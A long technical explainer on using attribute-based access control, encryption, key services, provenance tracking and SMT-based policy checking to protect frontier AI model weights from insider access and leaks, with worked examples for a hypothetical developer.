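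ForAllValues is the easiest operator to misuse. It checks whether every value in the request is on a list, and it also passes when there are no values. Amazon intends it for facts that can have several values and warns against using it for facts that have only one. If the developer used it to require "clearance = 4", the Elm training job with no clearance would pass and could read the weights. To prevent this, Amazon recommends adding a second condition, Null, which can require that the value exists.

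The AWS documentation is inconsistent about missing values. AWS states that ForAllValues is true when the value is missing, but a table on the operators page lists one such case as "No match". The developer should test each policy with a request that lacks the tag.

The developer's plan for Google Cloud has a similar weakness. It uses deny rules for levels 2, 3 and 4, so a resource with no level would probably match none of them. An inherited default of "level = 4" closes this gap.

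Preventing unlabeled files is better still. The 2014 guide notes that people usually can't put a file on a classified network until it has the proper markings. Applying this rule strictly to checkpoints could disrupt training runs, so the example developer accepts every file but first puts it in a holding bucket that only the training job and the labeling program can read. Once the file has a label, the program moves it to its project's bucket. If the program fails, the training run continues, but researchers have to wait for their checkpoints.

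### Stale values

An attribute can be correct in the company's records but out of date in the copy a system uses to decide access. Hu and colleagues explain that systems keep these copies, called caches, because fetching every attribute over the network for every request is slow. The less often a system refreshes its caches, the more likely it is to grant access to someone who has already lost it.

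This matters more when the facts change quickly. In the 2014 guide's example, a ship with an unreliable connection at sea can download everyone's attributes before it leaves and use them for the whole voyage, because the crew hardly changes. At an AI developer, people often change projects, and a laptop can become infected in minutes.

The longest time that someone can keep access after losing the right to it is roughly:

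exposure window = delay in recording the change + cache lifetime + session lifetime

Suppose the example developer's identity provider keeps a copy of the project list for 15 minutes and issues sessions that last an hour. (These numbers are invented.) A researcher who leaves Elm could keep her access as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | She stops working on Elm |
| 12:29 | The identity provider refreshes its copy of the project list, which still includes her |
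| 12:30 | Elm's lead removes her from the project |
| 12:43 | She logs in and gets a one-hour session with the tag "project = Elm" |
| 13:43 | The session ends |

She still has access for 103 minutes after leaving, close to the maximum of 105 (30 + 15 + 60). On a 10-gigabit connection, that is enough time to copy a 310 GiB model 23 times.

Shortening sessions to 15 minutes would reduce the maximum to an hour. Half of that would be the lead's delay, which no cache setting can shorten. If the departure is planned, the lead can set the end date in advance, and the identity provider can refuse to issue sessions that last beyond it, which reduces the window to zero. A dismissal is harder because it is sudden, so human resources should end the person's memberships before anyone tells her.

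The company may also need to cancel sessions that are already running. On AWS, requests made with temporary credentials include the credentials' issue time, and an example AWS policy accepts only credentials issued after a certain date. After a dismissal, the company could set that date to the current time, which would force everyone covered by the policy to log in again. It has to clear the cached project list first, or the dismissed researcher could log in and get the Elm tag back. Because permanent access keys have no issue time, a rule that allows only recent credentials refuses them, but a rule that denies old credentials does not block them.

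Continuous-access signals are more precise than waiting for a copy to expire. The system that detects a change sends a message to the systems that rely on the changed information. The OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines standard messages for this, for example when a session should end, an attribute in a login token has changed, or a device no longer meets the company's requirements. The receiving system can then end the session or check the person again. Because that system may not support the messages or act on them, and messages can get lost, the company still needs short sessions as a backup.

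The example developer sets a different limit for each attribute:

| Attribute | Authority | Longest time to keep a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Security team | 1 hour |
| Project | Project lead | 15 minutes |
| Device tier | IT department | 5 minutes |
| Incident | Security engineer on duty | No copies |

The 2019 guide by Hu and colleagues recommends keeping a recent copy of the attributes in case the original source is unavailable. The copy lets people keep working during an outage, but it also gives a dismissed employee a reason to cause one, because her old attributes would stay valid until the outage ended. During an outage, the developer could reasonably use the copy for files at levels 1 and 2 and refuse requests for files at levels 3 and 4.

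Updates can also cause errors if they arrive during a decision. Suppose the labeling program changes a file's label from (4, {Elm}) to (2, {Birch}). If the decision point reads the project just before the change and the level just after, it uses the label (2, {Elm}). An Elm member with clearance 2 would then get the file, although neither the old label nor the new one allows it. The 2019 guide recommends holding back updates until the decision in progress is finished.

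### Wrong values

Some values are wrong from the start, even though the right person entered them. A team may choose a low sensitivity level for its checkpoint because nobody has tested the model's hacking skills yet, or because a higher level would slow the work down. Neither restricting who can tag nor refreshing the caches helps with this.

As with mistakes in rules, staff will report a label that locks them out but probably not one that is too low, so the company has to look for those itself.

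NIST's guides call for verifying attributes but don't set an acceptable error rate. A developer can estimate its own error rate by having a second person relabel a random sample of files without seeing the first label. The sample should come from the lower levels, since a file labeled level 4 can't be labeled too low. Suppose the example developer has 5,000 files at levels 1 and 2. Reviewers check 300 of them and find six that belong higher. That is 2%, which suggests about 100 of the 5,000 files are labeled too low. With a sample this small, the real number could plausibly be from about 35 to 215. If the six errors all came from one team or one kind of file, the developer should check the rest of that group.

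Inflated clearances are easier to detect because a program can check every night whether each person's clearance matches the security team's latest vetting decision. The most likely errors are temporary increases that nobody reversed and clearances that someone copied from a colleague's account when setting up a new account.

Small error rates add up when a rule tests several attributes. If a decision depends on four attributes and each is independently correct 98% of the time, all four are correct in 0.98⁴, or about 92%, of requests. Many of the errors in the other 8% won't change the decision, but they are still a good reason not to add attributes that contribute little.

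### Recording how far to trust an attribute

NIST's main suggestion for dealing with doubtful values is to store information about each attribute alongside its value. In an example from the 2019 guide by Hu and colleagues, Joe Smith's record shows that the information is self-reported, came from a jobs website and was last updated in March 2015. Such a record may be good enough for a request for public information, but not for access to a sensitive system.

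The guide also gives examples of low, medium and high confidence. Self-reported values rank low, values from an authenticated source rank medium, and values from the original source rank high. An access rule can test this information like any other attribute. For level 4 weights, the example developer could add these conditions:

source(clearance(s)) = security team ∧ age(clearance(s)) ≤ 13 months

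The 13 months match the rescreening interval that the SL5 Standard sets for custodians of weights. If the security team falls behind, people will lose access without having done anything wrong, so the developer should warn them and the team a month ahead.

More broadly, the 2019 guide sorts the work of assuring attributes into five areas:

- **Preparation:** the attributes cover everything the policies need, and somebody governs each of them.
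- **Veracity:** the values are accurate and come from trustworthy sources.
- **Security:** nobody can tamper with the values in storage or on the way to the decision point.
- **Readiness:** the values are fresh, and backups exist.
- **Management:** the company can review attributes, delegate control over them and log their use.

A sample scheme then grades an organization on up to four levels in each area. For security, level 1 requires a secure attribute store and secure communication. Level 2 adds a dedicated store. Level 3 adds encrypted values and proof of who sent them, and level 4 adds protection against changes as the values pass between components.

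The scheme is useful as a checklist, but a developer shouldn't infer much from the grades. Hu and colleagues offer it as an example to adapt. They note that a decision may use one attribute with a low grade and another with a high one, but leave each organization to decide how to handle this. A cautious developer would trust the decision only as much as its weakest attribute, since excellent vetting records do little good if any engineer can edit a checkpoint's level.

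The guide is written mainly for organizations that share attributes with each other, and its sample scheme for attributes from inside the organization is less strict. The stricter requirements for transmission still seem appropriate when an AI developer sends attributes from its own identity provider to a rented cloud, because the attributes leave its systems.

### Binding a label to exact weights

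Tags usually sit next to a file rather than inside it, so they can end up on the wrong file. Cryptographic binding is meant to prevent this. The 2014 guide by Hu and colleagues describes it in these steps:

1. Software computes a hash of each of the file's attributes.
2. The authority digitally signs the whole set of hashes.
3. When someone opens the file, software checks the signature.
4. If the check fails, software compares the hashes to find out which attribute changed.

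If someone edits a checkpoint's level from 4 to 2, the signature no longer matches, and the system can refuse the request. That person can't create a new signature without the authority's secret key.

As the guide words it, however, the method hashes the attributes and not the file's contents. An attacker could replace the weights and leave the signed attributes alone, and the signature would still be valid. If the attributes don't identify a particular file, she could also copy a signed level 1 label onto a level 4 checkpoint. The solution is to include a hash of the contents in the signed set:

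label = sign(hash(weights), hash(project), hash(secrecy level), hash(integrity level), hash(version number))

Each label includes a version number because the signature on an old label remains valid after the label is replaced. Without the version number, someone could undo an increase from level 2 to level 4 by putting the old label back. The system also needs a protected record of the latest version number for each file, or it can't tell that a label is old.

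Hashing a large checkpoint takes time because software has to read all of it. At 2 gigabytes per second, the 1,863 GiB checkpoint described earlier would take about 17 minutes. Checkpoints usually consist of many files, so the developer can hash them in parallel and sign a list of the hashes. The developer can then check each file as it loads instead of reading the whole checkpoint first.

More basically, binding ties a label only to exact copies of the weights. If someone changes a single number, or an engineer quantizes the weights for good reasons, the new file has a different hash and no signed label matches it. The file is protected only if the company refuses access when a label is missing. A signature also can't show that the label was correct when it was signed.

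In model signing, the publisher applies the same technique to the weights, so anyone who loads the model can check that they are the ones the publisher released. The Open Source Security Foundation runs a project for this, called Model Signing. The project addresses whether a model is authentic and unchanged, so a developer who also wants to protect the model's sensitivity labels would have to include them in what is signed. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) calls the project a crucial building block but notes that tracking a model's full history takes additional tools.

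### Tracking where a model came from

A derived file's label is reliable only if the list of its inputs is complete, and an engineer can leave an input out. If she fine-tunes a level 4 Elm checkpoint on public data but records only the public data as an input, the labeling program will start the new model at level 1.

Atlas, a framework from Intel Labs, could make such omissions much harder. It produces the list from what the training system actually reads:

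1. Software attached to the training system hashes every dataset and model that goes in or comes out.
2. The job runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can prove which software is running.
3. When the job finishes, the software records what it did and signs the record with a key generated in that environment.
4. The record includes the hash of the record for each verified input, which links the new model to its sources and to their sources in turn.
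5. The records go into a log that allows additions but makes any later change detectable.

Before a job uses a file, a verification service checks who signed the file's records, whether its hash matches the expected value and whether the earlier steps ran as planned. The service can then trace the file's history as far back as the company's policy requires.

Atlas is designed to detect tampering by cloud providers, model-sharing sites and the producers of models and data. Using it for sensitivity labels would be a new application. In the example, the record would list the hash of the Elm checkpoint among the inputs, and the labeling program could look up the checkpoint's level. These records would also help the security team find every model affected by a change to a dataset's label. The engineer could still train on a machine that doesn't run Atlas, so the developer would also have to refuse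 to register models without a record.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype by fine-tuning the language model BERT and a system that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer in all their tests. Verification time grew in proportion to the size of the model, and storing earlier results cut it by up to half. They describe these tests as preliminary, and the models were tiny compared with those of a leading AI company. The same overhead would add at most about $6 million to a training run that cost $78 million, the figure RAND cites for GPT-4. A company might accept that for the final run but not for every experiment.

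The larger obstacle is hardware, because the prototype relies on a security feature of Intel CPUs, while large models train mostly on GPUs and other accelerators. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that support for attesting these chips is limited, and expect newer confidential-computing features to cover more of the process. Until then, the evidence is stronger for the data going to and from the accelerators than for the computation that produces the weights.

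## Enforcement on stored files, decryption keys and running jobs

Even with correct labels and a sound rule, ABAC protects a checkpoint only where a policy enforcement point (PEP) controls access to it. Cloud storage has a built-in PEP, but the weights have to leave storage before anyone can train or run the model. Most of the places they go next have no PEP that applies the company's rule.

### One checkpoint's path

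Suppose an Elm training job loads a level 4 checkpoint, and an inference server, which answers users' prompts, later runs the same weights. They pass through four places:

| Place | Does anything check the attribute rule? | Who else could copy the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Object storage | Yes, on every request to read a file | Anyone with a link or key that bypasses the rule |
| Training server's disk | No, only the operating system's file permissions apply | The server's administrators, and later jobs if the copy remains |
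| Accelerator memory | No | Privileged software on the same server, unless the hardware blocks it |
| Inference server | Only for prompts, if the company has a rule for them | The server's administrators |

Jobs often save a copy of a file on the training server's disk so that they can restart quickly. This copy is easy to forget, and it usually lacks the tags that the original had in cloud storage. The storage log records the approved job's one download but nothing after that. If nobody deletes the copy when the job ends, a Birch job that runs on the same server the next day may be able to read it.

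Checking every storage request helps when circumstances change partway through a download. If the security team declares an incident at Elm after a job has fetched 200 of a checkpoint's 500 files, the storage service can refuse the other 300, but it can't take back the files the job already has.

### Links that bypass the rule

Storage services also let people share files through pre-authorized links. Someone with access signs a web address, and anyone who has the address can use it. On Amazon, the link carries the signer's rights, so the service checks the signer's tags rather than those of the person who opens it. Azure uses shared access signature (SAS) tokens. If someone signs a token with the storage account's master key, Azure checks the signature, the expiry date and the permissions written into the token, but not the requester's project or clearance.

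Microsoft (2023) describes how one of its researchers exposed internal files this way. While contributing to open-source AI models, the researcher put a storage link in a public GitHub repository. The link's token covered far more than the models, giving access to an internal storage account that held backups of two former employees' workstations and their internal Teams messages. The security company Wiz found the link and reported it on June 22, 2023, and Microsoft cut off access two days later. Microsoft's scanning system had already detected the link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive.

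Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* gives the size of the exposure and the history of the link. The token first appeared on GitHub in July 2020 and expired in October 2021. The next day, someone extended it to 2051. An expiry date therefore offers little protection if staff can extend it by 30 years when it becomes inconvenient.

The token also allowed its holder to overwrite and delete files. The public models were in a format based on Pickle, so an attacker could have hidden malicious code in them and infected the computers of people who followed Microsoft's download instructions. Microsoft says the exposure put no customer data and no other internal services at risk. Wiz reports that the backups contained secret keys and passwords to Microsoft services, which Microsoft doesn't mention. Both companies could be right if the passwords no longer worked.

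Labels would not have prevented any of this. The storage account was private, and a token signed with the master key would have given access to the backups even if they had been tagged "level = 4".

Microsoft recommends tokens that last an hour or less and cover as few files and actions as possible. This is hard to enforce for tokens signed with the master key because, according to Wiz, anyone with that key can create a token on their own computer, and Azure keeps no record of it. To cancel one such token, the company has to replace the master key, which cancels every other token signed with it. Some tokens can instead refer to a policy stored in Azure, which the company can withdraw for one container of files at a time.

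For model weights, the simplest solution is to disable the master keys, which a company using role conditions on Azure should do anyway. Staff could still use their own logins to create tokens that last at most seven days. That is long enough to copy a model, so the example developer bans links of any kind for levels 3 and 4. It also keeps files meant for the public in a separate storage account, as Wiz advises, so a link that grants too much access would expose only those files.

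### A separate key for each checkpoint

Encryption can extend the rule to copies outside storage. If the weights are unreadable without a key, the company can check the requester's attributes when it releases the key, wherever the file happens to be. The usual method is envelope encryption:

1. The job that saves the checkpoint generates a random data key.
2. It encrypts the weights with the data key before uploading them.
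3. It sends the data key to a key service, which encrypts, or "wraps", that key with a master key that never leaves the service.
4. The job stores the wrapped key next to the encrypted weights and erases the original data key.
5. To load the checkpoint later, another job sends the wrapped key and its own credentials to the key service.
6. The service checks the access rule. If the rule permits the request, the service unwraps the data key and returns it.
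7. The job decrypts the weights.

The second step matters because, with cloud providers' standard encryption, the storage service itself often decrypts the file for any request it allows, so someone with a leaked link can still download readable weights.

If each Elm checkpoint has its own key, each one needs a separate access decision, whereas a single key for all of Elm would let one approved request open every checkpoint. Separate keys also let the key service log who opened which checkpoint. When the access rule changes, no one has to re-encrypt a 1,863 GiB file, because the service applies the new rule to the next request.

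*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies envelope encryption to model files. It extends the Safetensors format and gives each tensor (a block of weights) its own data key. The file also contains two access policies, one for the program that loads the model and one for the key service. A digital signature covers both, so loosening either policy invalidates the file. The key service's policy matters more for security because a thief could modify the loading program to ignore the other one.

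The key service returns the master key rather than individual data keys, so if a developer uses one master key for several checkpoints, releasing it for one allows all of them to be decrypted. The file's header, which lists the name and shape of every tensor, stays readable. This lets existing software index the file, but it also reveals much of the model's architecture, which a developer may want to keep secret.

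Encryption made models much slower to load in the researchers' tests. With the inference program vLLM, a model with 32 billion parameters took 112 seconds to load instead of 8, but then generated text at about the same speed as without encryption. The delay came mostly from the prototype's extra copying of data in memory. Decryption took 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds needed to load one tensor of about 300 MiB. At that rate, decrypting a 310 GiB model would take about a minute, which is short compared with a training job that runs for weeks.

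The access decision itself takes far less time. In *Revocation-Ready CP-ABE Key Management for Blockchain-Based IoT Data Sharing*, Chiu (2026) found that a simplified key server took 1.26 milliseconds on average to check a policy and return a key. The test ran on one laptop, so a real network would add to this. At that rate, if 10,000 servers started at once and the key service handled them one by one, the last would wait about 13 seconds.

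The key service becomes a critical system. If it fails, no job can load a checkpoint, and if the company loses the master key, it loses every model that depends on that key.

### Releasing keys to approved programs

If a key service checks only the person requesting the key, an approved researcher can use that key to decrypt the weights anywhere. A stricter service releases the key only to a particular program running on hardware that can prove what it is running.

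Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe a system of this kind that Google uses to study how people use its AI features. It protects users' data rather than weights:

1. A user's phone encrypts some data, such as a transcript from Google's Recorder app, and attaches an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the data, down to the exact version and its privacy settings.
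2. Google's servers receive the encrypted data but can't read it.
3. A processing program starts inside a trusted execution environment and produces a signed statement of which code is running.
4. The key service, which runs in such an environment too, compares the statement with the policy. It releases the decryption key only if they match.
5. The program encrypts its output for the next approved program, until the last one produces statistics that Google's analysts may see.

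Before sending anything, the phone also checks that the key service's software and the access policy appear in a public log, so outsiders can find out which programs Google has approved.

For a level 4 Elm checkpoint, the policy could specify one version of the inference server, with settings that prevent it from exporting weights. Elm's researchers could then send prompts to the model, but neither they nor the server's administrators could obtain the key. In ABAC terms, the main subject attribute is the hash of the running code, and a person's clearance determines only whether she may use the server.

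The arrangement protects an AI developer less than it protects Google's users. The phone attaches the policy before Google receives the data, so Google can't loosen the policy afterward. At an AI company, the owner of the weights also writes the policy, so an insider who can get a new program approved can get the weights.

Google's key service can also record how often a program has used each upload. It stores these records together with the keys, so anyone who wipes the records also destroys the keys. A developer that limits downloads of its weights needs similar protection for its counter, because a thief could otherwise reset it to zero.

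The service also erases keys when they expire, which makes every remaining copy of the data unreadable. A company could use this to dispose of old checkpoints or text whose license has run out. Cheu and colleagues caution that outsiders can't verify that Google deletes data on time, partly because the service has no fully trusted clock. Google's service keeps its keys only in the memory of a group of servers, so restarting the whole group would destroy them. That is acceptable for short-lived user data, but a developer would want a well-guarded backup of the key to a model that cost $100 million.

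As with Atlas, the bigger obstacle is the hardware. Google's system ran a model with 4 billion parameters on ordinary processors, and GPU support was planned but not yet available. The system also doesn't prevent leaks through side channels, such as a program's timing or pattern of memory use.

### Attribute-based encryption

Attribute-based encryption builds the access policy into the encrypted file, so no server has to make a decision when someone opens it. In the most relevant version, an authority creates a public key and a master key. It uses the master key to give each person a private key that matches her attributes. Anyone can then encrypt data with the public key under a policy such as this:

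project = Elm AND (clearance = 3 OR clearance = 4)

If A is the set of attributes in someone's private key and P is the file's policy, then:

decrypt(private key for A, file under P) = the data if P(A) is true; otherwise it fails

People can't combine their keys to satisfy a policy, because the authority mixes a different random value into each person's key. For example, an Elm member with clearance 2 and a Birch member with clearance 4 can't open a level 4 Elm file together.

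This kind of encryption is too slow for large files, so in practice it protects only the keys to them. Akcay, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *From See to Shield*, use it to share photographs that contain private details. Software finds things like faces and signatures, and sorts them into four groups by sensitivity. Each group has an ordinary encryption key, and the bundle for a group contains its own key and those of all lower groups:

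bundle 3 = key 3, key 2, key 1

Attribute-based encryption then locks each bundle under its own policy. A person tries the most sensitive bundle first and works down until one opens. She sees the parts of the picture she is authorized to view, and the rest stays scrambled.

The bundles would suit the example developer's levels, since someone with clearance 3 may read levels 1 to 3. But if all level 4 files shared one key, anyone who obtained a leaked copy could open every file. It would be better to give each checkpoint its own data key and lock that key under a policy, as Chiu's design does.

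#### Speed

On a laptop, Akcay and colleagues took 11.46 seconds to encrypt an average image and between 0.55 and 0.72 seconds to decrypt it. The files grew by 38%. These figures probably wouldn't apply to model weights. Encryption time rose with the number of pixels, so ordinary encryption of the image may account for much of that time, and the files may have grown because scrambled pixels are harder to compress. Zhu and colleagues added only 178 kilobytes to a model of more than 60 gigabytes.

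Chiu's measurements are more relevant because they time the key operations alone. Locking a key under a six-part policy took up to 186 milliseconds. Getting a usable key back took 11.84 milliseconds, about nine times as long as with the key server. Neither delay matters for a checkpoint that takes minutes to load.

#### Revocation

Taking access away is much harder. A key server can refuse the next request, but with attribute-based encryption, a person who leaves Elm still has a private key that identifies her as a member. *Multiparty Authorization for Secure Data Storage in Cloud Environments* (2025) explains that the data's owner therefore has to issue new keys and re-encrypt the data whenever someone loses access. In tests in *Fast Revocable Attribute-Based Encryption with Data Integrity for Internet of Things* (2025), replacing a file's policy took about twice as long as encrypting the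 file initially.

A common solution is to make private keys expire. *ABEAT* (2026), which presents a scheme for encrypted group messages, does this by adding a timestamp to the attributes. With 100 recipients, the timestamp added less than a millisecond to an encryption time of 210 milliseconds.

Chiu divides time into epochs and adds the current epoch to every policy. When a new epoch begins, the authority updates the private keys of everyone who still has access, and the system re-encrypts each file's data key under the new epoch without changing the large files. In a test with 30 files, a contractor could open all of them before losing access but could not decrypt any of the re-encrypted keys afterward.

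Shorter epochs remove people's access sooner but take more computing time. With 200 files over three minutes, 60-second epochs took 129 seconds of computing and 10-second epochs took 775, or about 0.2 seconds per file per epoch in both cases. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 files and one-hour epochs would need about 18 minutes of computing every hour, which is manageable.

A more serious problem is that the data keys don't change. Chiu's system keeps the old locked keys in a permanent record, and the contractor's old private key still opens those. If he can also get the encrypted files, he can read them, including ones he never opened while he had access. To prevent this, a developer would have to delete the old locked keys or re-encrypt the weights with new data keys. Chiu acknowledges that nothing can protect weights that someone has already decrypted and saved.

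#### Other limits

Hu (2023), in the NIST report *Overview and Considerations of Access Control Based on Attribute Encryption*, lists further drawbacks of attribute-based encryption. It handles environment conditions and deny rules badly, and the example developer needs environment conditions for attested laptops and deny rules for incidents. It controls who can read a file but not who can change or delete it. The authority that issues the keys can decrypt everything. A quantum computer could also break the usual schemes, and in 2023 Hu considered the quantum-resistant ones impractical. A thief could copy an encrypted checkpoint now and decrypt it once such a computer exists, which would be a concern if the checkpoint stays valuable for many years.

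Inside a company, a key service is therefore the better choice. Attribute-based encryption is more attractive for files that go where no key service is available, such as a dataset on a partner's isolated network.

### Jobs that can read more than their users

Many companies run a shared platform for analyzing models or processing data under a single service account. Administrators often let that account read every bucket so that jobs never fail for lack of permission. But the storage service receives only the platform's attributes, which in effect are clearance 4 and membership in every project. An Elm member with clearance 2 can therefore use the platform to open a level 4 Birch checkpoint, and the storage service will allow it and log the access under the platform's name instead of hers.

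The remedy is to pass the user's attributes along with the job. When she submits a job, the platform sends her signed login token and its own credentials to the service that issues storage credentials. That service returns a short-lived credential that grants access only to what both she and the platform may read.

On AWS, session tags can carry a user's attributes, so the policies that govern her own downloads also apply to her jobs. The platform that runs the jobs must not be able to choose the tags, or anyone who broke into it could claim clearance 4. Taking the tags from a token signed by the identity provider prevents this, because the platform can't alter the token.

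Long training runs still need their own workload identity, because a run that depended on one engineer's attributes would stop when she changed teams.

Shared caches are another gap in enforcement. To save time, a cluster may keep recently used datasets on a disk that every job can reach. If a Birch job loads a restricted dataset, an Elm job may be able to read it from the cache without an access check. The developer can keep a separate cache for each project and sensitivity level, or leave the cached files encrypted so that each job has to request the key. Scheduling jobs from different projects on separate servers also helps.

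### Weights in memory

Once a program has readable weights in memory, ABAC no longer governs what it does with them. A researcher allowed to load a model can usually copy it too, because both require the same key and data. If she loses her clearance while the program is running, the key service will refuse her next request, but the program will still have the weights. To cut off her access, the company has to stop the program, and by then she may have saved a copy.

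The most effective precaution is to let fewer people and programs hold the weights. Someone who only needs a model's answers can send prompts to an inference server, but people who fine-tune a model or study its internal workings need programs with direct access to the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues propose narrowing the gap further with an accelerator that decrypts the weights only inside itself and encrypts them again before the rest of the server can reach them. An attacker who controlled the server would then see only encrypted data. Current chips don't provide this much protection. For example, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on protections in the server's main processor, and the makers of commercial chips don't claim that their chips resist physical attacks.

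Approving each operation separately isn't enough either. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which an attacker combines several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, addresses this by having the chip's firmware also verify the sequence of operations. The company could instead run only code that it has verified can't leak the weights, alone or in combination. That wouldn't require new chips, but it could make the software considerably harder to write.

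## Checking what a set of rules allows

An auditor at the example developer might ask who can read a particular Elm checkpoint today. With an access list, the answer is the list itself. With roles, someone looks up which roles may open the checkpoint and who holds them. ABAC keeps no such list, so the company has to run its rules for every person and program, under every circumstance that could change the result.

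### How many requests there are to check

Suppose the developer has 300 staff and 700 automated jobs. Access to a level 4 Elm checkpoint also depends on whether the device is attested and whether there is an incident at Elm, so one checkpoint takes:

(300 + 700) × 2 × 2 = 4,000 evaluations

For 6,000 files and three operations, the total is 72 million decisions. Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, computed all 600,000 decisions of one policy in under half a second on a 2014 laptop. At that speed, 72 million would take about a minute.

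Ten more yes-or-no conditions would multiply the count by 1,024, though, and the minute would become 17 hours. If a condition depends on a file name or network address, there are too many possible values to try them all.

The word "today" is also ambiguous. If a researcher's laptop fails attestation at noon, she can't read the checkpoint, but she may be able to five minutes later, after a restart. The auditor should therefore ask who has access or could get it by changing conditions they control. This includes people who can edit the checkpoint's tags.

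### Reports, simulations and logs

One solution is to compute in advance who can reach what. In June 2025, AWS (2025) added a report to its IAM Access Analyzer that shows which users and roles inside a company can reach selected storage and databases. The tool runs daily and evaluates several kinds of policy together. Before that, according to AWS, security teams had to review policies by hand or search them for suspicious patterns.

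The report would only partly answer the auditor's question at the example developer, because its researchers all share one AWS role. It would show that the role can reach the Elm bucket, but the developer would still have to look up which people get the right session tags. A daily check can also miss someone who gains and loses access between checks. If more than 3,000 users and roles can reach a resource, the tool returns an error instead of a list, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer error findings*. That error would itself be alarming for a bucket of weights, because it would mean that thousands of users and roles can reach it.

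The same tool has a separate report on access from outside the company. When it can't determine whether a policy allows outside access, it reports the access anyway (AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*). For model weights, false alarms are better than missed access, because a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm but can't investigate access the report leaves out.

A report can also describe the people who have access instead of naming them. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, by Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, presents the method behind IAM Access Analyzer, which condenses a policy into a few statements of who has access. The Elm checkpoint would need only one statement: anyone on Elm with clearance 4, on an attested device, when there is no incident. The description stays correct as people join and leave, but an auditor will probably want the names as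 well.

Simulation tests a rule change before it takes effect. The developer could replay last month's requests under the new rule and review every decision that differs. This is a good way to find out whose work the change would interrupt, but it is much worse at finding new security holes, because last month's requests probably don't include an attempt to steal the weights.

Finally, the developer can log the attributes behind each decision:

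```
10:42  read elm-0417  Permit  (policy version 31)
requester 212: project = Elm, clearance = 4
file: project = Elm, level = 4
device: attested   incident: none
```

Suppose requester 212 had clearance 4 that morning only because someone copied it from a colleague's account, and the security team corrected it to 2 at noon. Anyone who checks the current records would conclude that the system should have refused the download. The log shows that the rule worked and the clearance was wrong. But the log only covers requests that people made, so it can't replace a report on who could have made one.

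### Asking a solver for a violation

Instead of trying requests one at a time, a company can check all of them at once with a solver. This is a program that looks for values that make a set of logical statements true, or proves that there are none. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, an Amazon tool that translates policies into such statements. A policy's allow and deny statements become one formula:

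granted = (allow₁ ∨ allow₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(deny₁ ∨ deny₂ ∨ …)

Here ¬ means "not". To check a property, the company asks the solver for a request that the policy grants and the property forbids.

The example developer wants to be sure that no one below clearance 4 can read a level 4 checkpoint. In the standard input language for these solvers, the query looks like this:

```
(declare-const clearance Int)
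(declare-const level Int)
(declare-const on_project Bool)
(declare-const attested Bool)
(declare-const incident Bool)

(define-fun permit () Bool
  (and on_project
       (>= clearance level)
       (or (<= level 2) attested)
       (not incident)))

(assert (and (<= 1 clearance) (<= clearance 4)))
(assert permit)
(assert (= level 4))
(assert (< clearance 4))
(check-sat)
```

The first five lines name the facts that can vary, and "permit" is the developer's rule. The "assert" lines describe a violation: a valid clearance, a request that the rule permits, a level 4 checkpoint and a requester below clearance 4. The solver returns "unsat", which means that no such request exists, because the clearance would have to be both at least 4 and less than 4.

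Now suppose someone adds an exception so that storage engineers can open any checkpoint during a repair:

permit = ¬incident ∧ (usual rule ∨ (repair ∧ attested))

This time the solver answers "sat" and can supply an example:

```
clearance = 1    level = 4    on_project = false
attested = true  incident = false  repair = true
```

An engineer with clearance 1 who doesn't work on Elm can read its most sensitive checkpoint during a repair. The developer can either add a clearance condition to the exception or decide that repairs justify the risk. The example makes this choice clear to someone who would have missed the problem in a long policy.

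The proof covers only the cases included in the query. This query assumes that everyone has a clearance, so the proof doesn't cover the Elm training job, which has none. Zelkova handles missing values by adding a true-or-false variable for whether each value in a condition exists. The proof also assumes that the attributes are correct, so it would still hold if a dangerous checkpoint were wrongly labeled level 2.

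Another difficulty is knowing which properties to check. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues give the example of a course folder. One policy lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Another lets everyone read the whole folder, then denies students the answers. Both policies would pass a check that students can't read the answers. But the second also opens the folder to the public, and Zelkova finds this by checking whether it grants any access that the first does not. The example developer could run the same comparison whenever it changes a rule, to find any new access, including kinds that nobody had thought to prohibit.

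The wildcards in Amazon's policies make these questions extremely hard to solve in theory, but Zelkova answered 99% of them in under 160 milliseconds. *CloudSec* (2023) presents a tool that works in a similar way but, unlike Zelkova, is open source. It reports that some queries suddenly became much slower to solve. *Cedar* (2024) presents an open-source policy language designed to be easy to analyze. For XACML policies, a program called Margrave can show the effects of a change.

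### Results from Amazon's own analyzer

Zelkova analyzes one policy at a time, but access on AWS often depends on several. Suppose the Elm bucket belongs to one AWS account and a training job's role belongs to another. The bucket's policy grants read access to the job's whole account without naming the role, and the role's own policy allows it to read the bucket, so AWS allows the request. An analyst who looked only for the role in the bucket's policy would conclude that the job had no access.

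*Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an analyzer that follows this kind of delegation. In tests on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, the analyzer agreed with Amazon's real decision software every time. The tests also revealed two cases missing from Amazon's public documentation, which Amazon then revised.

The analyzer handles about two million requests a week inside Amazon. In a random sample of one million, the median answer took 182 milliseconds, and 99% took no more than 349. One of Amazon's security tools uses it to list everyone who can reach highly sensitive customer data, such as payment and health records. Another uses it to check whether proposed changes to company-wide policies would grant access that should never exist or remove access that applications need.

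This is good evidence that the method is fast and accurate enough for a very large company. Barnett and colleagues, who work at Amazon, don't report how many dangerous permissions it found or mention model weights among the data it protects.

### Policy mining

All these checks require a written policy. A company moving from access lists to ABAC may have thousands of permissions but no written rules. Policy mining software infers the rules from existing permissions or from access logs. For example, if everyone who can read Elm's level 3 checkpoints is on Elm and has clearance 3 or 4, the software might propose those two conditions as the rule.

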